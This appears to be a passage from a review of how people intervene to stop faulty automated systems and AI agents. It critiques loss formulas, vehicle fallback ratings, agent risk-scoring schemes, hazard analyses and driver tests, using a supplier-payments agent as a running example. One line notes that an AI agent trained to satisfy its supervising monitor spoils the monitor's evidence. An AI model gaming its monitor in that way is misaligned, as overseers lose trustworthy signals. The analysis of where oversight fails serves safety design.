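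Bouke splits *e* further, into the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and the probability that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Training mostly affects the attempts, while permissions and isolation mostly affect their success. Halving either probability halves *e*. The numbers are hard to find, since none of the agent evaluations Bouke audited reported enough to estimate the whole model.

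### Expected loss at different levels of automation

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the chance of intervention into a formula for money. The expected loss from one decision is

*P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],*

where *F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *A* is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and *S* is the severity of the loss. P(F) is the chance that the system gets a decision wrong, P(H | F, A) is the chance that the error then causes harm at that level of automation, and E[S | H] is the average loss when it does. The middle term is 1 − *c* under another name, so this is the earlier formula for expected harm, counted per decision instead of per year.

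The derivation needs few assumptions: harm happens only after a failure, harmless decisions add no loss, and the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. If every failed output that the system carries out does harm, the middle term is the probability that the system carries out a failed output. Srivastava and Sah consider this useful because designers can influence and measure that probability, for example through the speed of a kill switch or the time it takes to detect a fault. The condition that every such output does harm is strong, though, because many wrong actions are harmless or easy to reverse. A blocked action can also do harm if a patient needed it.

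*A* is the largest of three components. The first is decision authority, which is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. The second rises towards 1 as people become less able to override the system, and the third as they become slower to detect its failures. *A* takes the largest value because any one of the three can be enough to let a failure through. For example, people won't use an override if they don't notice the fault, and noticing it quickly doesn't help if they can't override the system.

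Because *A* is a maximum, any agent that decides for itself has an *A* of 1 from its decision authority score alone, and neither faster alarms nor a better override can lower it. An agent that waits ten minutes before each action while a clerk watches therefore scores the same as one that nobody can stop. Class C3 in car safety has the same weakness.

Srivastava and Sah don't follow the rule in their own examples. They give the trading firm Knight Capital an automation level, *A*, of about 0.9, although they describe its order execution as fully autonomous, which should score 1. They give a version with mandatory human approval of anomalous orders 0.3, but approval alone should score at least 0.5. They also assume the same 15% chance of harm at *A* = 0.3 in one example and at *A* = 0.1 in another. In practice, the level of automation doesn't affect the calculations, and the results depend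 on the probability they choose for each scenario. Their proposed measure of how sensitive losses are to automation, the percentage rise in loss for a 1% rise in *A*, therefore doesn't mean much yet.

The assumption that automation does not change the failure rate is also open to doubt, though it is plausible where one team builds the model and another decides how to deploy it. A company may test a system more carefully because it will run unsupervised, which would make removing people look less dangerous than it is. The automated system may also handle more decisions and encounter more unusual cases, which would make removing people look more dangerous than it is. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge both possibilities.

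### The credit example

Their worked example is a lender whose AI system makes 1,000 credit decisions a month. The system gets 3% of them wrong, and each harm costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation.

| | Almost fully automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that gets through | 85% | 15% |
| Harms per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
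| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review saves $1,050,000 a month. If it costs $100,000, the lender is $950,000 better off.

Srivastava and Sah assumed the 85% and the 15% rather than measuring how many errors credit reviewers catch, so the example demonstrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence that review works. The 15% is also optimistic, because reviewers see only approvals above $10,000. To catch 85% of all failures, they would have to catch nearly every failure they see, and almost no failures could occur in smaller loans or in rejections.

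The lender can be much more confident that review is worth paying for than about how much it will save. The reviewers cost as much as two harms, so they pay for themselves if they stop two more of the 30 failures than the automated process would. If they let half of the failures through, the monthly loss is $750,000 and the lender still comes out $425,000 ahead. The decision depends more on the $50,000 cost per harm. At $3,000 per harm, review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewers caught 85% of the failures.

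### The Knight Capital calculation

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to a real event, the faulty software release that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They set the chance of harm after a failure at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, their estimate of the firm's maximum exposure. From

*$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million*

they conclude that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing.

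The calculation is wrong because it treats a loss that happened once as the average loss over many deployments. A single loss of $440 million is compatible with nearly any probability of failure, P(F). If Knight's releases failed in this way once in 1,000 times, the expected loss per release would have been $450,000, but the actual loss from this failure would not have changed. Estimating P(F) would require knowing how many comparable releases went well.

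Srivastava and Sah then compare two remedies. Better oversight, with a halt within five minutes and human approval of anomalous orders, would cut the chance of harm from 0.9 to an assumed 0.15 and the expected loss to $74 million. Better testing would cut the failure probability from 0.98 to an assumed 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million. Testing is the better remedy by these figures, but Srivastava and Sah conclude that Knight should have spent substantially more on deployment controls and less on model accuracy.

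The figures support neither conclusion. The formula is a product, so dividing either probability by some number divides the loss by the same number. Testing reduces the loss more than oversight does because Srivastava and Sah assumed that testing would make failures 9.8 times rarer and that oversight would make harm only six times less likely. If those two numbers were swapped, oversight would reduce the loss more.

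Their general argument for oversight has a similar flaw. They claim that money spent on oversight brings a proportionally higher return when most failures get through. But their condition for the best use of a budget multiplies the return on better testing by P(H | F, A) and the return on better oversight by P(F). A high chance that failures get through therefore makes testing more valuable, because each failure that testing prevents would probably have done harm. Oversight may still be the better investment for a company that has spent years improving its model and nothing on ways to stop it, because the first improvements are usually the cheapest. However, that argument depends on costs, and the paper has no data on them.

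Treating the outcome as either harm or no harm also fits Knight poorly, because the loss grew for as long as the software ran. If it grew at a constant rate, the firm lost nearly $10 million a minute, and a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. This estimate requires neither a failure probability nor a value for *A*. It supports fast intervention better than the paper's argument does, and it suggests that analysts should make severity depend on intervention time when harm accumulates.

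In the paper's formula, the best level of automation is the one with the lowest total of operating cost, oversight cost and expected loss. To guarantee that such a minimum exists, Srivastava and Sah assume that each further step of automation adds at least as much to the chance of harm as the step before. In the race model, however, each extra minute of delay adds less to the chance of harm than the minute before. If harm takes 1 minute on average, slowing the intervention from 30 seconds to 1 minute raises the chance of harm from 33% to 50%, while slowing it from 5 minutes to 10 raises it only from 83% to 91%. A company that already reacts too slowly therefore adds little risk by reacting even more slowly, and the cheapest option under the formula may be either very fast oversight or none at all.

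### What a real test would need

Srivastava and Sah leave the empirical work to others but describe what it would require. Researchers would need more than 500 incidents from several sectors, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Domain experts would have to rate how automated each system was, with a kappa above 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Researchers would also have to quantify each loss and find out how many systems were running without incident, since they can't calculate rates from harm counts alone.

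Even then, companies that automate heavily may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much risk they accept. Researchers could get around this by studying rules that require human review above a threshold. Loans just above and just below the threshold should be similar apart from the review, so a difference in harm between them probably comes from the review. Researchers could also compare regions that introduced such a rule early with regions that introduced it late. To separate P(F) from P(H | F, A), they would need records of failures that were caught in time. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting these near misses, but most AI deployments have nothing as standardised.

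Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, seems to come closest to such a test. Perez had two language models code 1,400 incidents independently, resolved their disagreements by fixed rules or by hand, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Something stopped the system in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic systems.

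Perez's figures neither confirm nor refute Srivastava and Sah's prediction that automation makes harm harder to stop, although they seem to contradict it. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs that worked in real time. Most were withdrawals by companies or orders from courts and agencies, which can come long after the first harm. The catalogue also misses most faults that somebody caught early. Suppose two systems each have 1,000 faults, and operators quietly catch 900 in the first and 100 in the second. The catalogue would contain at most 100 incidents from the first and 900 from the second, and the share of these that somebody later stopped would not reflect the difference in supervision. The coding is also uncertain, because the two models reached a kappa of only 0.46 on what stopped each system and agreed even less often on how autonomous it was.

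### Fallback in place of a driver

The discussion so far has assumed that a system without an operator has no control at all, but a driverless vehicle may have a backup that brings it to a stop. A vehicle with such a backup is clearly safer than one without it. The C3 rating that Schildbach expects for driverless vehicles doesn't reflect this difference.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde and colleagues propose rating the fallback the way engineers rate the driver. They call the property *transferability*, meaning the ability to hand over safely from the main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault becomes dangerous. The inequality for human control still applies, so the fallback must detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and finish it in less than the time to harm. A fallback can be much faster than a person. If it needs 6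 seconds on average and harm takes a minute, the race formula gives a 91% chance of success, compared with 17% for a person who needs 5 minutes.

Transferability has four classes:

| Class | Fallback | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Full backup, no interruption | Always reaches a minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced function | Stops on the shoulder or in another safe place |
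| T2 | Partial or uncertain | Controlled stop in the lane |
| T3 | None, or none that works in time | Undefined or unsafe |

Engineers assign a class by injecting faults and counting successful fallbacks. Shinde and colleagues require them to use the lower end of the confidence interval rather than the observed success rate, and to state the type of fault and the driving conditions. Proving a good class therefore takes many tests. After 300 tests without a failure, engineers can claim a success rate of at least about 99% with 95% confidence. To claim 99.99%, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

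*Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Shinde and colleagues include it because, without a driver, much of the remaining human ability to avoid a crash lies with people outside the vehicle. They check whether the vehicle moves as expected for the situation, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals match its movements and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst result determines the class, from P0 (good) to P3 (bad). The vehicle must also make its intention clear early enough for people to respond. For example, if a pedestrian has to decide within 4 seconds whether to cross and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the intention must be clear within 2.5 seconds.

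The two ratings combine into a single controllability class:

*C_u = min(3, T + penalty),*

where the penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a perfect fallback that nobody can anticipate gets C2, for example, and one without a working fallback always gets C3.

### The gap between designed and achievable fallback

Shinde and colleagues also compare the class a vehicle is designed to meet with the class it can achieve in a particular situation. The gap is the achievable class minus the designed class. If the gap is 1, engineers have to qualify the claim that the vehicle meets its designed class, test more, or keep the vehicle out of those situations. If the gap is 2 or more, the claim is invalid in those situations unless they change the design or the permitted conditions.

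If a driverless lorry's main computer fails on a motorway, a backup is designed to steer it onto the shoulder (T1). Drivers behind can easily tell what it is doing (P1), so C_u is 1. If roadworks block the shoulder, the lorry can only stop in its lane (T2), a gap of 1. The drivers behind can't tell whether it is slowing down or stopping (P2), which adds a penalty of 1, and C_u rises to 3. If engineers used C_u in place of the usual controllability class, with the worst severity and exposure, the event would move from ASIL B to ASIL D. They might lower the exposure by one class because blocked shoulders are less common than open ones, which would give ASIL C. In either case, a rating based on the design alone would be too low for this stretch of road.

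The rule has no empirical basis, and Shinde and colleagues call it illustrative. They mention the alternative of taking the worse of the two classes, which would give the stopped lorry C2 instead of C3. Nobody has compared the rules with data on real hazards. For now, they propose reporting C_u next to the official class, without lowering an ASIL because of a good fallback. They also forbid counting the same fallback twice. If the lorry's backup earns it a better controllability class, the manufacturer normally can't also present that backup as the safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL.

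Similarly, if developers train the driving software to score well on the predictability checks, they can no longer use those scores as independent evidence that people can anticipate what the software will do. The same would apply to an AI agent that learns to satisfy the monitor meant to supervise it.

### Safe states for agents

How well these risk models transfer to AI agents depends on whether the agents have a safe state to reach. In automated driving this state is called the *minimal risk condition*, and according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), no single fault may prevent the vehicle from reaching it. In practice, most parts of the driving system need a backup. A vehicle stopped on the shoulder is usually safe enough, but stopping may be the most dangerous option for an AI agent.

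Suppose a treasury agent buys $10 million worth of euros for a client and is about to sell them forward to protect the client against a fall in the exchange rate. If someone halts the agent between the two trades, the client is exposed to exchange-rate movements until somebody notices. The fallback could make the second trade, which is better if the order was genuine, or reverse the first, which is better if the order itself was faulty. It therefore needs some information about what went wrong. The designed and achievable classes can also differ, because a fallback that reliably reverses trades on a weekday afternoon may have no market to trade in on a Saturday.

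Stopping safely is harder still during medical treatment. Doctors treat a dangerously high level of potassium with insulin, and give glucose with it so that the patient's blood sugar doesn't fall too far. An agent that stops after giving the insulin but before giving the glucose leaves the patient in more danger than if it had never started or had carried on. The insulin can't be removed, so the safe state is one in which the patient has received glucose and someone is checking their blood sugar. The fallback therefore has to give the glucose and find a nurse.

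*Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) defines a safe state as any state in which the risk is below a set budget. This definition covers these cases because it doesn't require the system to stop, and it allows the same state to be safe at one moment and unsafe at another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that people be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop it, and it makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. That works for a trade that the bank can cancel. For the insulin, the hospital would have to specify before the agent starts how to bring the patient to safety from each step of the treatment, and who or what will do it if the agent can't.

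## Expert assessments of AI agents: scoring schemes and hazard analyses

Few companies know how often their staff stop a faulty agent in time, so the probabilities they put into a mathematical model are usually guesses. Scoring schemes for AI agents avoid these probabilities by having an expert rate properties such as autonomy and reversibility on short scales. A formula or set of rules then turns the ratings into a risk level, which determines the safeguards the agent needs.

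The supplier payments agent is a convenient test because the clerk needs 6.5 minutes to cancel a wrong payment and has time only because of the 10-minute hold. A scheme that properly accounts for human intervention should therefore rate the agent as clearly riskier without the hold. All the ratings for this agent are invented, and another rater might choose different ones.

### Multiplying impact by autonomy

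Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for financial institutions, which have to keep an inventory of their models and sort them by risk:

*R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T*

*I* is the harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10, and *A* is its degree of autonomy, from 1 to 5. *T* depends on the agent's tools. A tool counts 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. *T* can't exceed 20, so a long list of harmless tools doesn't push an agent to the top of the scale. The maximum score is 38. Tier 1, which has the strictest controls, covers scores of 28.5 or more, tier 2 covers scores from 15.2 up to 28.5, and tier 3 covers the rest.

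| A | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
| 2 | A person may intervene; actions go ahead after a timeout |
| 3 | A person reviews logs of the actions daily |
| 4 | A person sees only the exceptions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

Level 2 describes the payment hold almost exactly. Suppose the agent has an impact of 8 and a *T* of 7, based on two tools for reading internal data, one for reading external data and one for wire transfers. With the hold, it scores 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 7 = 12.4 and is in tier 3. If the company removes the hold and nobody reviews the payments, *A* rises to 5, the score rises to 26.8 and the agent moves to tier 2.

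Multiplying impact by autonomy makes sense, because losing control matters more when the agent can do more harm. For an agent with an impact of 2, the same change would add only 3.6 points instead of 14.4. But raising *A* from 2 to 5 always multiplies *I* × *A* by 2.5, however fast the harm occurs, whereas in the race model, removing the operator increases expected harm far more when the harm is slow than when it is fast. The autonomy scale also doesn't include times, so an agent would keep its autonomy score of 2 even if the company cut its hold from ten minutes to one second.

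Approval has an even stronger effect. With *A* at 1, the highest possible score is 14, which is still in tier 3, the lowest tier. An agent that makes irreversible transfers of any size therefore stays in tier 3 as long as a person approves each one, even at a rate of hundreds an hour. Before deployment, tier 1 agents have to pass adversarial tests and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. When monitoring software detects a mild change in an agent's reasoning, staff have 2 days to review it in tier 1 and 14 days in tier 3 before the software quarantines the agent.

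### Averages that dilute the worst ratings

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) rate an AI agent from 1 to 3 on four properties: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far the damage spreads) and policy mutability (how often retraining or updates change the agent's behaviour). The Agentic Risk Score is the weighted average of these ratings, and each institution chooses its own weights. They make engineering controls such as a kill switch and continuous monitoring mandatory for agents that score 2.5 or above, a threshold they call provisional.

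Suppose 3 is the worst rating on every scale and all weights are equal. With the hold, the payments agent might get 2 for autonomy, 2 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 1 for mutability, an average of 1.75. Without it, autonomy and reversibility rise to 3, which raises the average to 2.25. The agent now has the worst rating on the two properties that matter most for intervention, yet it still doesn't need a kill switch, because its model rarely changes and the damage stays within one firm.

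The result also depends on choices that have little to do with the clerk. If the company gives autonomy and reversibility 35% of the weight each and the other two 15% each, the score is 2.55 and the controls become mandatory. A company that wants to avoid the controls can choose weights that produce a lower score. If the agent runs on a model that its vendor updates periodically, a mutability rating of 2 brings the equally weighted score to exactly 2.5, so whether the company has to install a kill switch would depend on the vendor's release schedule.

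A more basic problem is that Aldridge and Krawciw use the reversibility scale in both directions. They give a fraud-detection agent a 1 because nobody can undo the harm of declining a legitimate payment, but they give a hedge fund a 2 to 3 because its positions were hard to sell at a fair price. If 1 means irreversible, removing the hold lowers the payments agent's reversibility from 2 to 1 while raising its autonomy from 2 to 3, so its score stays at 1.75. The fraud agent's published ratings average between 2.0 and 2.5, so it reaches the threshold only at the top of its range. With the scale reversed, it would score 2.5 to 3.0 and always need the controls.

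*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) also uses a weighted average, but it scores individual actions and can do so while the agent is running. For each action, a language model proposes the relevant kinds of risk and scores each from 0 to 1, and people can correct the results. The average is multiplied by 100 to give a score called gamma. With the paper's sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 triggers safeguards such as a confirmation prompt, and one above 60 goes to a person. In one example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing someone's personal data. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity.

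The example covers consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact and privacy. Suppose a held supplier payment scores 0.2 for consent, 0.5 for autonomy and 0.3 for each of the others, which gives a gamma of 32 with equal weights. If removing the hold raises autonomy and reversibility to the maximum of 1, gamma rises to 56, but the payment still isn't referred to a person. The effect weakens as a company adds dimensions. With ten equally weighted dimensions, two at the maximum contribute only 20 points.

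AURA partly remedies this. Alongside gamma, it calculates how unevenly the risk is distributed, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the payments agent, this spread rises from 20 to 72 when the hold disappears. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when an action has a low gamma and a high spread. A person who reads both numbers would therefore probably notice the change, but a rule that uses only gamma would miss it.

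Because AURA can make an agent wait for a person, it can also restore some of the control the company has removed, but its memory may undermine this. To save time, the software stores its scores and reuses them when the same action recurs. If the record of a payment doesn't mention the hold, the old score of 32 stays in place after the hold is gone. The memory also adapts to the user. In the sign-up example, if a user consistently approves the agent's requests, the agent may later complete low-risk sign-ups without asking. A clerk who approved payments without checking them could lose her chance to intervene in the same way.

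### Letting the worst rating decide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Four directly concern intervention or its consequences: autonomy, action authority (what the agent may do), blast radius and reversibility. The others include how many systems the agent can reach, how long it remembers things and how sensitive its data are.

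Their illustrative ratings for physical agents, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, show why an average isn't enough. These agents get a 3 on all four of the dimensions just named, but they also get five 1s, including one for not supervising other agents, so their average is only 1.92. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a "critical dimension" approach, under which a single 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier.

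They also keep the average, supposedly to separate low risk from medium risk, but under their rules it never changes the result. An agent with only 1s is low risk, a single 2 makes it medium risk, and a single 3 makes it high risk. The worst rating therefore determines the risk level, except that an agent rated separately at level 5 of Feng's autonomy levels is also high risk.

Even with the hold, the payments agent is in the high-risk tier because it can execute transactions and access an outside system, the bank's. Removing the hold raises its autonomy and reversibility ratings from 2 to 3. With plausible ratings on the other ten dimensions, the average rises from 1.75 to 1.92, but the tier stays the same because it is already the highest, like class C3 in car safety.

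The rule also puts very different agents in the same tier. Of the seven types that Liu and colleagues rate, four are high risk, three are medium and none are low. A tool that only advises a doctor handles regulated data, so it is in the same tier as a driverless car, even though the doctor makes the final decision. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may seem too restrictive but argue that flagging a serious risk early helps developers build in safeguards. That is reasonable for a company with two or three agents. A company with two hundred would probably find most of them in the top tier, which calls for measures such as third-party validation and possibly board approval. It would need another way to decide which agents to deal with first.

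Here is what the four schemes do with the payments agent:

| Scheme | Method | With hold | Without hold | Change in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact × autonomy, plus tools | 12.4 | 26.8 | Lowest tier to middle tier |
| Aldridge and Krawciw | Average of four ratings | 1.75 | 2.25, or 1.75 if 1 means irreversible | None; below the threshold of 2.5 |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | Average for each action | 32 | 56 | None; medium band |
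| Liu and colleagues | Worst of twelve ratings | High | High | None |

Only one scheme moves the agent to a different level, and none of the results depend on the clerk's 6.5 minutes or the bank's 10. A company could fix much of this by recording the intervention time and the time to harm next to the score. It would then see that cutting the hold to six minutes already puts most of the clerk's control at risk, although the ratings might not change.

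### Oversight as a cause and a result of the rating

The payment hold is hard to score partly because it both gives the clerk a chance to intervene and keeps the payment reversible for ten minutes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates these two functions. It adapts Feng's five autonomy levels and adds five levels of agency, which is what the agent can perceive and affect. Reversibility belongs to agency because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it.

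On their scales, the payments agent has autonomy level 5 with or without the hold, since it never waits for approval. A checkpoint, where the agent always stops until a person decides, would lower its autonomy to level 4 at that step. The hold instead affects agency, which is level 4 for a pending record that staff can still change and level 5 for a completed payment. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj record the same change as an increase in autonomy from 2 to 5. Either choice is defensible, but a company that takes its autonomy scale from one scheme and its reversibility scale from another could easily count the hold twice or leave it out.

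Safin and Balta also argue that companies can't choose an agent's levels of autonomy and agency independently. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it has to be limited to actions it can perform reliably by itself. They consider an agent that continuously scans new legislation viable even at high autonomy, because it can only read. Without the hold, the payments agent combines high autonomy with high agency, which they regard as the hardest combination to deploy.

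Many organisations choose the oversight after they have rated the risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends keeping a person in the loop for medium and high risks and having a person monitor the system when the risk is low. This is sensible as long as the rating doesn't already assume the oversight. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the payments agent has a low score largely because of the hold. If the company drops the hold because the score is low, it removes the main reason for the low score.

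The solution is to score the agent twice. The first score assumes that nobody can intervene, and the company uses it to choose the oversight. The second includes that oversight. For the payments agent, the scores are 26.8 and 12.4, and the difference shows how heavily the company relies on the clerk. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj call their result the "inherent risk score", but risk managers normally use that term for the risk before any controls. Because their formula includes human oversight, a reader could mistake the second score for the first.

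### Whether raters agree and scores predict harm

A small difference in judgement can change an agent's tier. If one rater gives the payments agent without a hold an impact of 8 and another gives it a 9, the scores are 26.8 and 29.8, and only the second puts it in tier 1. If someone reads the payment logs every morning, autonomy is 3 instead of 5 and the score falls to 17.2. Daily review limits the total damage, but it can't stop any single payment, and a day of wrong payments at €5,000 a minute comes to €7.2 million.

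Even the designers of a scheme can find it hard to apply. Liu and colleagues place transaction agents in the medium tier. They describe these agents as executing purchases and payments, which is a 3 on action authority by their own definitions, but they give them a 1, the rating for agents that can only read or advise. They also rate the agents' actions as fully reversible. The agents would be high risk if the definitions were applied as written. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently, but they don't report having two people independently rate the same agent.

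Some evidence suggests that autonomy is particularly hard to rate. The two language models that coded incidents for Perez agreed even less on how autonomous each system was than on what had stopped it. The models worked from incident reports, so experts who know a system well might do better. But AURA relies on a language model for much the same kind of judgement. Satta Chiris and Mishra themselves note that such models can give different answers to questions with the same meaning, and conclude that they can't evaluate risk reliably on their own in most contexts. They therefore add human review, which brings back the problem of reviewers approving without checking.

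None of the four schemes comes with a test like the CAST project's, which checked analysts' ratings for cars against a simulator. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and made one fail. Their software blocked the six agents that depended on the failed agent, directly or through others, and left the remaining ten running. This design is useful for stopping agents automatically, since it doesn't depend on a clerk noticing anything. But the software blocks dependent agents by definition, and the simulation didn't examine whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

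Aldridge and Krawciw come closest to checking a score against a real loss. They rate Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that, according to the press reports they cite, shrank from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026, after its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell its shares at a discount. People made the fund's decisions, so it gets a 1 for autonomy and a 1 for mutability, with a 2 to 3 for reversibility and a 3 for blast radius. They point out that a score based only on autonomy and mutability would have made the fund look safe. But with equal weights, the full score is also well below the threshold of 2.5, at between 1.75 and 2.0. Reversibility and blast radius would together need at least 75% of the weight for the fund to reach the threshold.

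One case, scored after the event and involving no AI agent, is a weak test, but it suggests that the threshold is too high for a system that can do enormous damage in only one or two ways. In a proper test, independent raters would score many agents before deployment, and researchers would later record how much harm each agent caused, if any.

### Looking for ways control can fail

Even an accurate score does little to help a company decide what to fix. Hazard analysis instead lists ways people could lose control, usually without a numerical rating. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

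The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as money going to a fraudster, and then draw the control loop. For the payments agent, the clerk is the controller, and her control actions are cancelling a payment and suspending the agent. The agent and the bank form the process she controls, and the alerts and the payment list on her screen are her feedback. Her picture of what the agent is doing comes from this feedback and may be wrong or out of date.

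The analysts then go through each control action and consider four ways in which it could lead to a loss:

| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| The clerk doesn't take it when it is needed | The alert looks like a routine one, so she cancels nothing |
| She takes it when it does harm | She suspends the agent during a genuine payment run, and suppliers go unpaid |
| She takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | She cancels the payments before suspending the agent, which submits them again |
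| It ends too soon or lasts too long | She lets the agent resume before anyone has corrected the bank details |

Finally, they trace the loop to work out how each of these could happen. Delay is an especially important cause. Suppose the company decides its staff receive too many alerts and starts sending them in batches every five minutes. A wrong payment can now wait up to five minutes before the clerk can notice it, which raises her intervention time from 6.5 minutes to as much as 11.5. She notices the alert, understands it correctly and tries to cancel the right payment, but the bank has already released it, even though nothing in the loop has malfunctioned.

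Delay can also turn a correct decision into a harmful one. If the payment list is several minutes old, it may show the clerk a wrong payment as pending after the money has left. She cancels it and sends the same amount to the supplier's real account. If she learns only at the next update that her cancellation was rejected, the company has already paid twice.

Each scenario leads to a design requirement. In this case, the bank's hold could start when the payment appears on the clerk's screen rather than when the agent submits it, so that slow feedback no longer uses up her time. The screen could also show how old its information is. A score of 12.4 or 1.75 doesn't indicate either change.

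This kind of analysis shows that removing the hold leaves the clerk with no effective control action against a single wrong payment, because cancelling it no longer works at any point. The analysts have to look for other controls, such as a limit on daily transfers or a rule that the agent can't use changed bank details until someone has phoned the supplier.

The same analysis applies to the other controllers. The agent is one, because it controls the company's bank account, and the forged email misinforms it about where the supplier's money should go. The manager who sets the length of the hold is another. She hears from suppliers whenever the hold makes a payment late, but she may never hear about the wrong payments that the clerk cancels, so the hold seems to her to cause complaints and prevent nothing. An analysis that covers her part of the loop could reveal this problem before she removes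 the hold. Reporting the cancelled payments to her would be a simple remedy.

### Early concepts and everyday variation

STPA works best when analysts already have a design to draw. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) applies the same theory to a written description of a system that nobody has built yet. Suppose a proposal for the payments agent includes a promise that staff will be able to stop erroneous payments. The analysts would try to identify who is responsible for this, what information they get and how much time they have. They might find that nobody is assigned that responsibility at weekends, although the agent runs every day. Correcting this in the proposal is much cheaper than correcting it after the bank has built its interface.

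The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from how people normally get the work done. Analysts describe each function, such as checking an invoice, by its input and output, the conditions and resources it needs, what controls it and how much time it has. They then consider how ordinary variations in several functions could combine. For instance, the clerk has more invoices at the end of the month, so she might take 5 minutes instead of 3 to notice a problem, and 4 minutes instead of 2 to understand it. Both delays are ordinary and neither would matter alone, but together they raise her intervention time from 6.5 to 10.5 minutes, just longer than the hold.

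These methods don't normally produce a probability. They can show that batched alerts could make the clerk respond too late, but not whether this will happen once a week or once in ten years, so a company can't use them to tell whether a change has halved its risk. The list of scenarios also depends on who writes it. Analysts who don't know that the clerk covers for a colleague at lunch will leave that delay out, and finding no further scenarios doesn't prove there are none.

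Companies that build and run AI agents publish only part of how they supervise them, so an outsider who reconstructs the control loop from public documents may include a review that staff routinely skip, or miss an internal safeguard that works. The resulting scenarios are plausible ways to lose control, but the company itself would have to check them against its logs and its staff's actual response times.

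## Experiments on whether people intervene in time

A company has to test its staff to know how quickly they can stop a faulty AI agent. Carmakers have long tested drivers by causing a fault on purpose and recording what the driver does.

### Twenty drivers and no failures

RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) is the European car industry's voluntary guideline for these tests. It covers advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as adaptive cruise control, which help with steering or speed while the driver stays responsible. Carmakers have three ways to make the final case that drivers can control a system: a panel of experts can assess it, ordinary drivers can try it, or the development team can recommend approval directly.

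For the test with ordinary drivers, the code recommends 20 participants, all of whom have to pass. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, the manufacturer may then assume that 85% of drivers can control the situation. Engineers use this result to justify class C2, which covers faults that drivers can normally control.

The 85% comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all drivers can control a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *p^n*. With *p* at 85%, the chance of 20 passes out of 20 is only 3.9%, so a system that no more than 85% of drivers can control will rarely pass. The lowest share that a clean result supports with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which *p^n* equals 0.05:

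*p = 0.05^(1/n).*

| Passes without a failure | Share of drivers supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The number of participants needed grows so quickly because risk depends on the share of people who fail. In the formula for expected harm, *f* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, raising *c*, the share of people who intervene in time, from 90% to 99% cuts the harm to a tenth, but demonstrating the higher share takes about ten times as many participants. A test in which all 20 drivers succeed can't distinguish a fault that everyone can handle from one that one driver in eight can't.

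The rule also often fails good systems. If 95% of drivers can control a fault, the chance that 20 out of 20 pass is only 36%. If the manufacturer instead plans for 30 participants and allows one failure, the same system would pass 55% of the time, and a pass would still support the 85% claim with 95% confidence. But the manufacturer has to choose the plan beforehand. If it tests 20 drivers and recruits ten more only after seeing one failure, a system that 85% of drivers can control has a 6.6% chance of passing, either with the first 20 or after the extra ten, which is more than the 5% the method allows.

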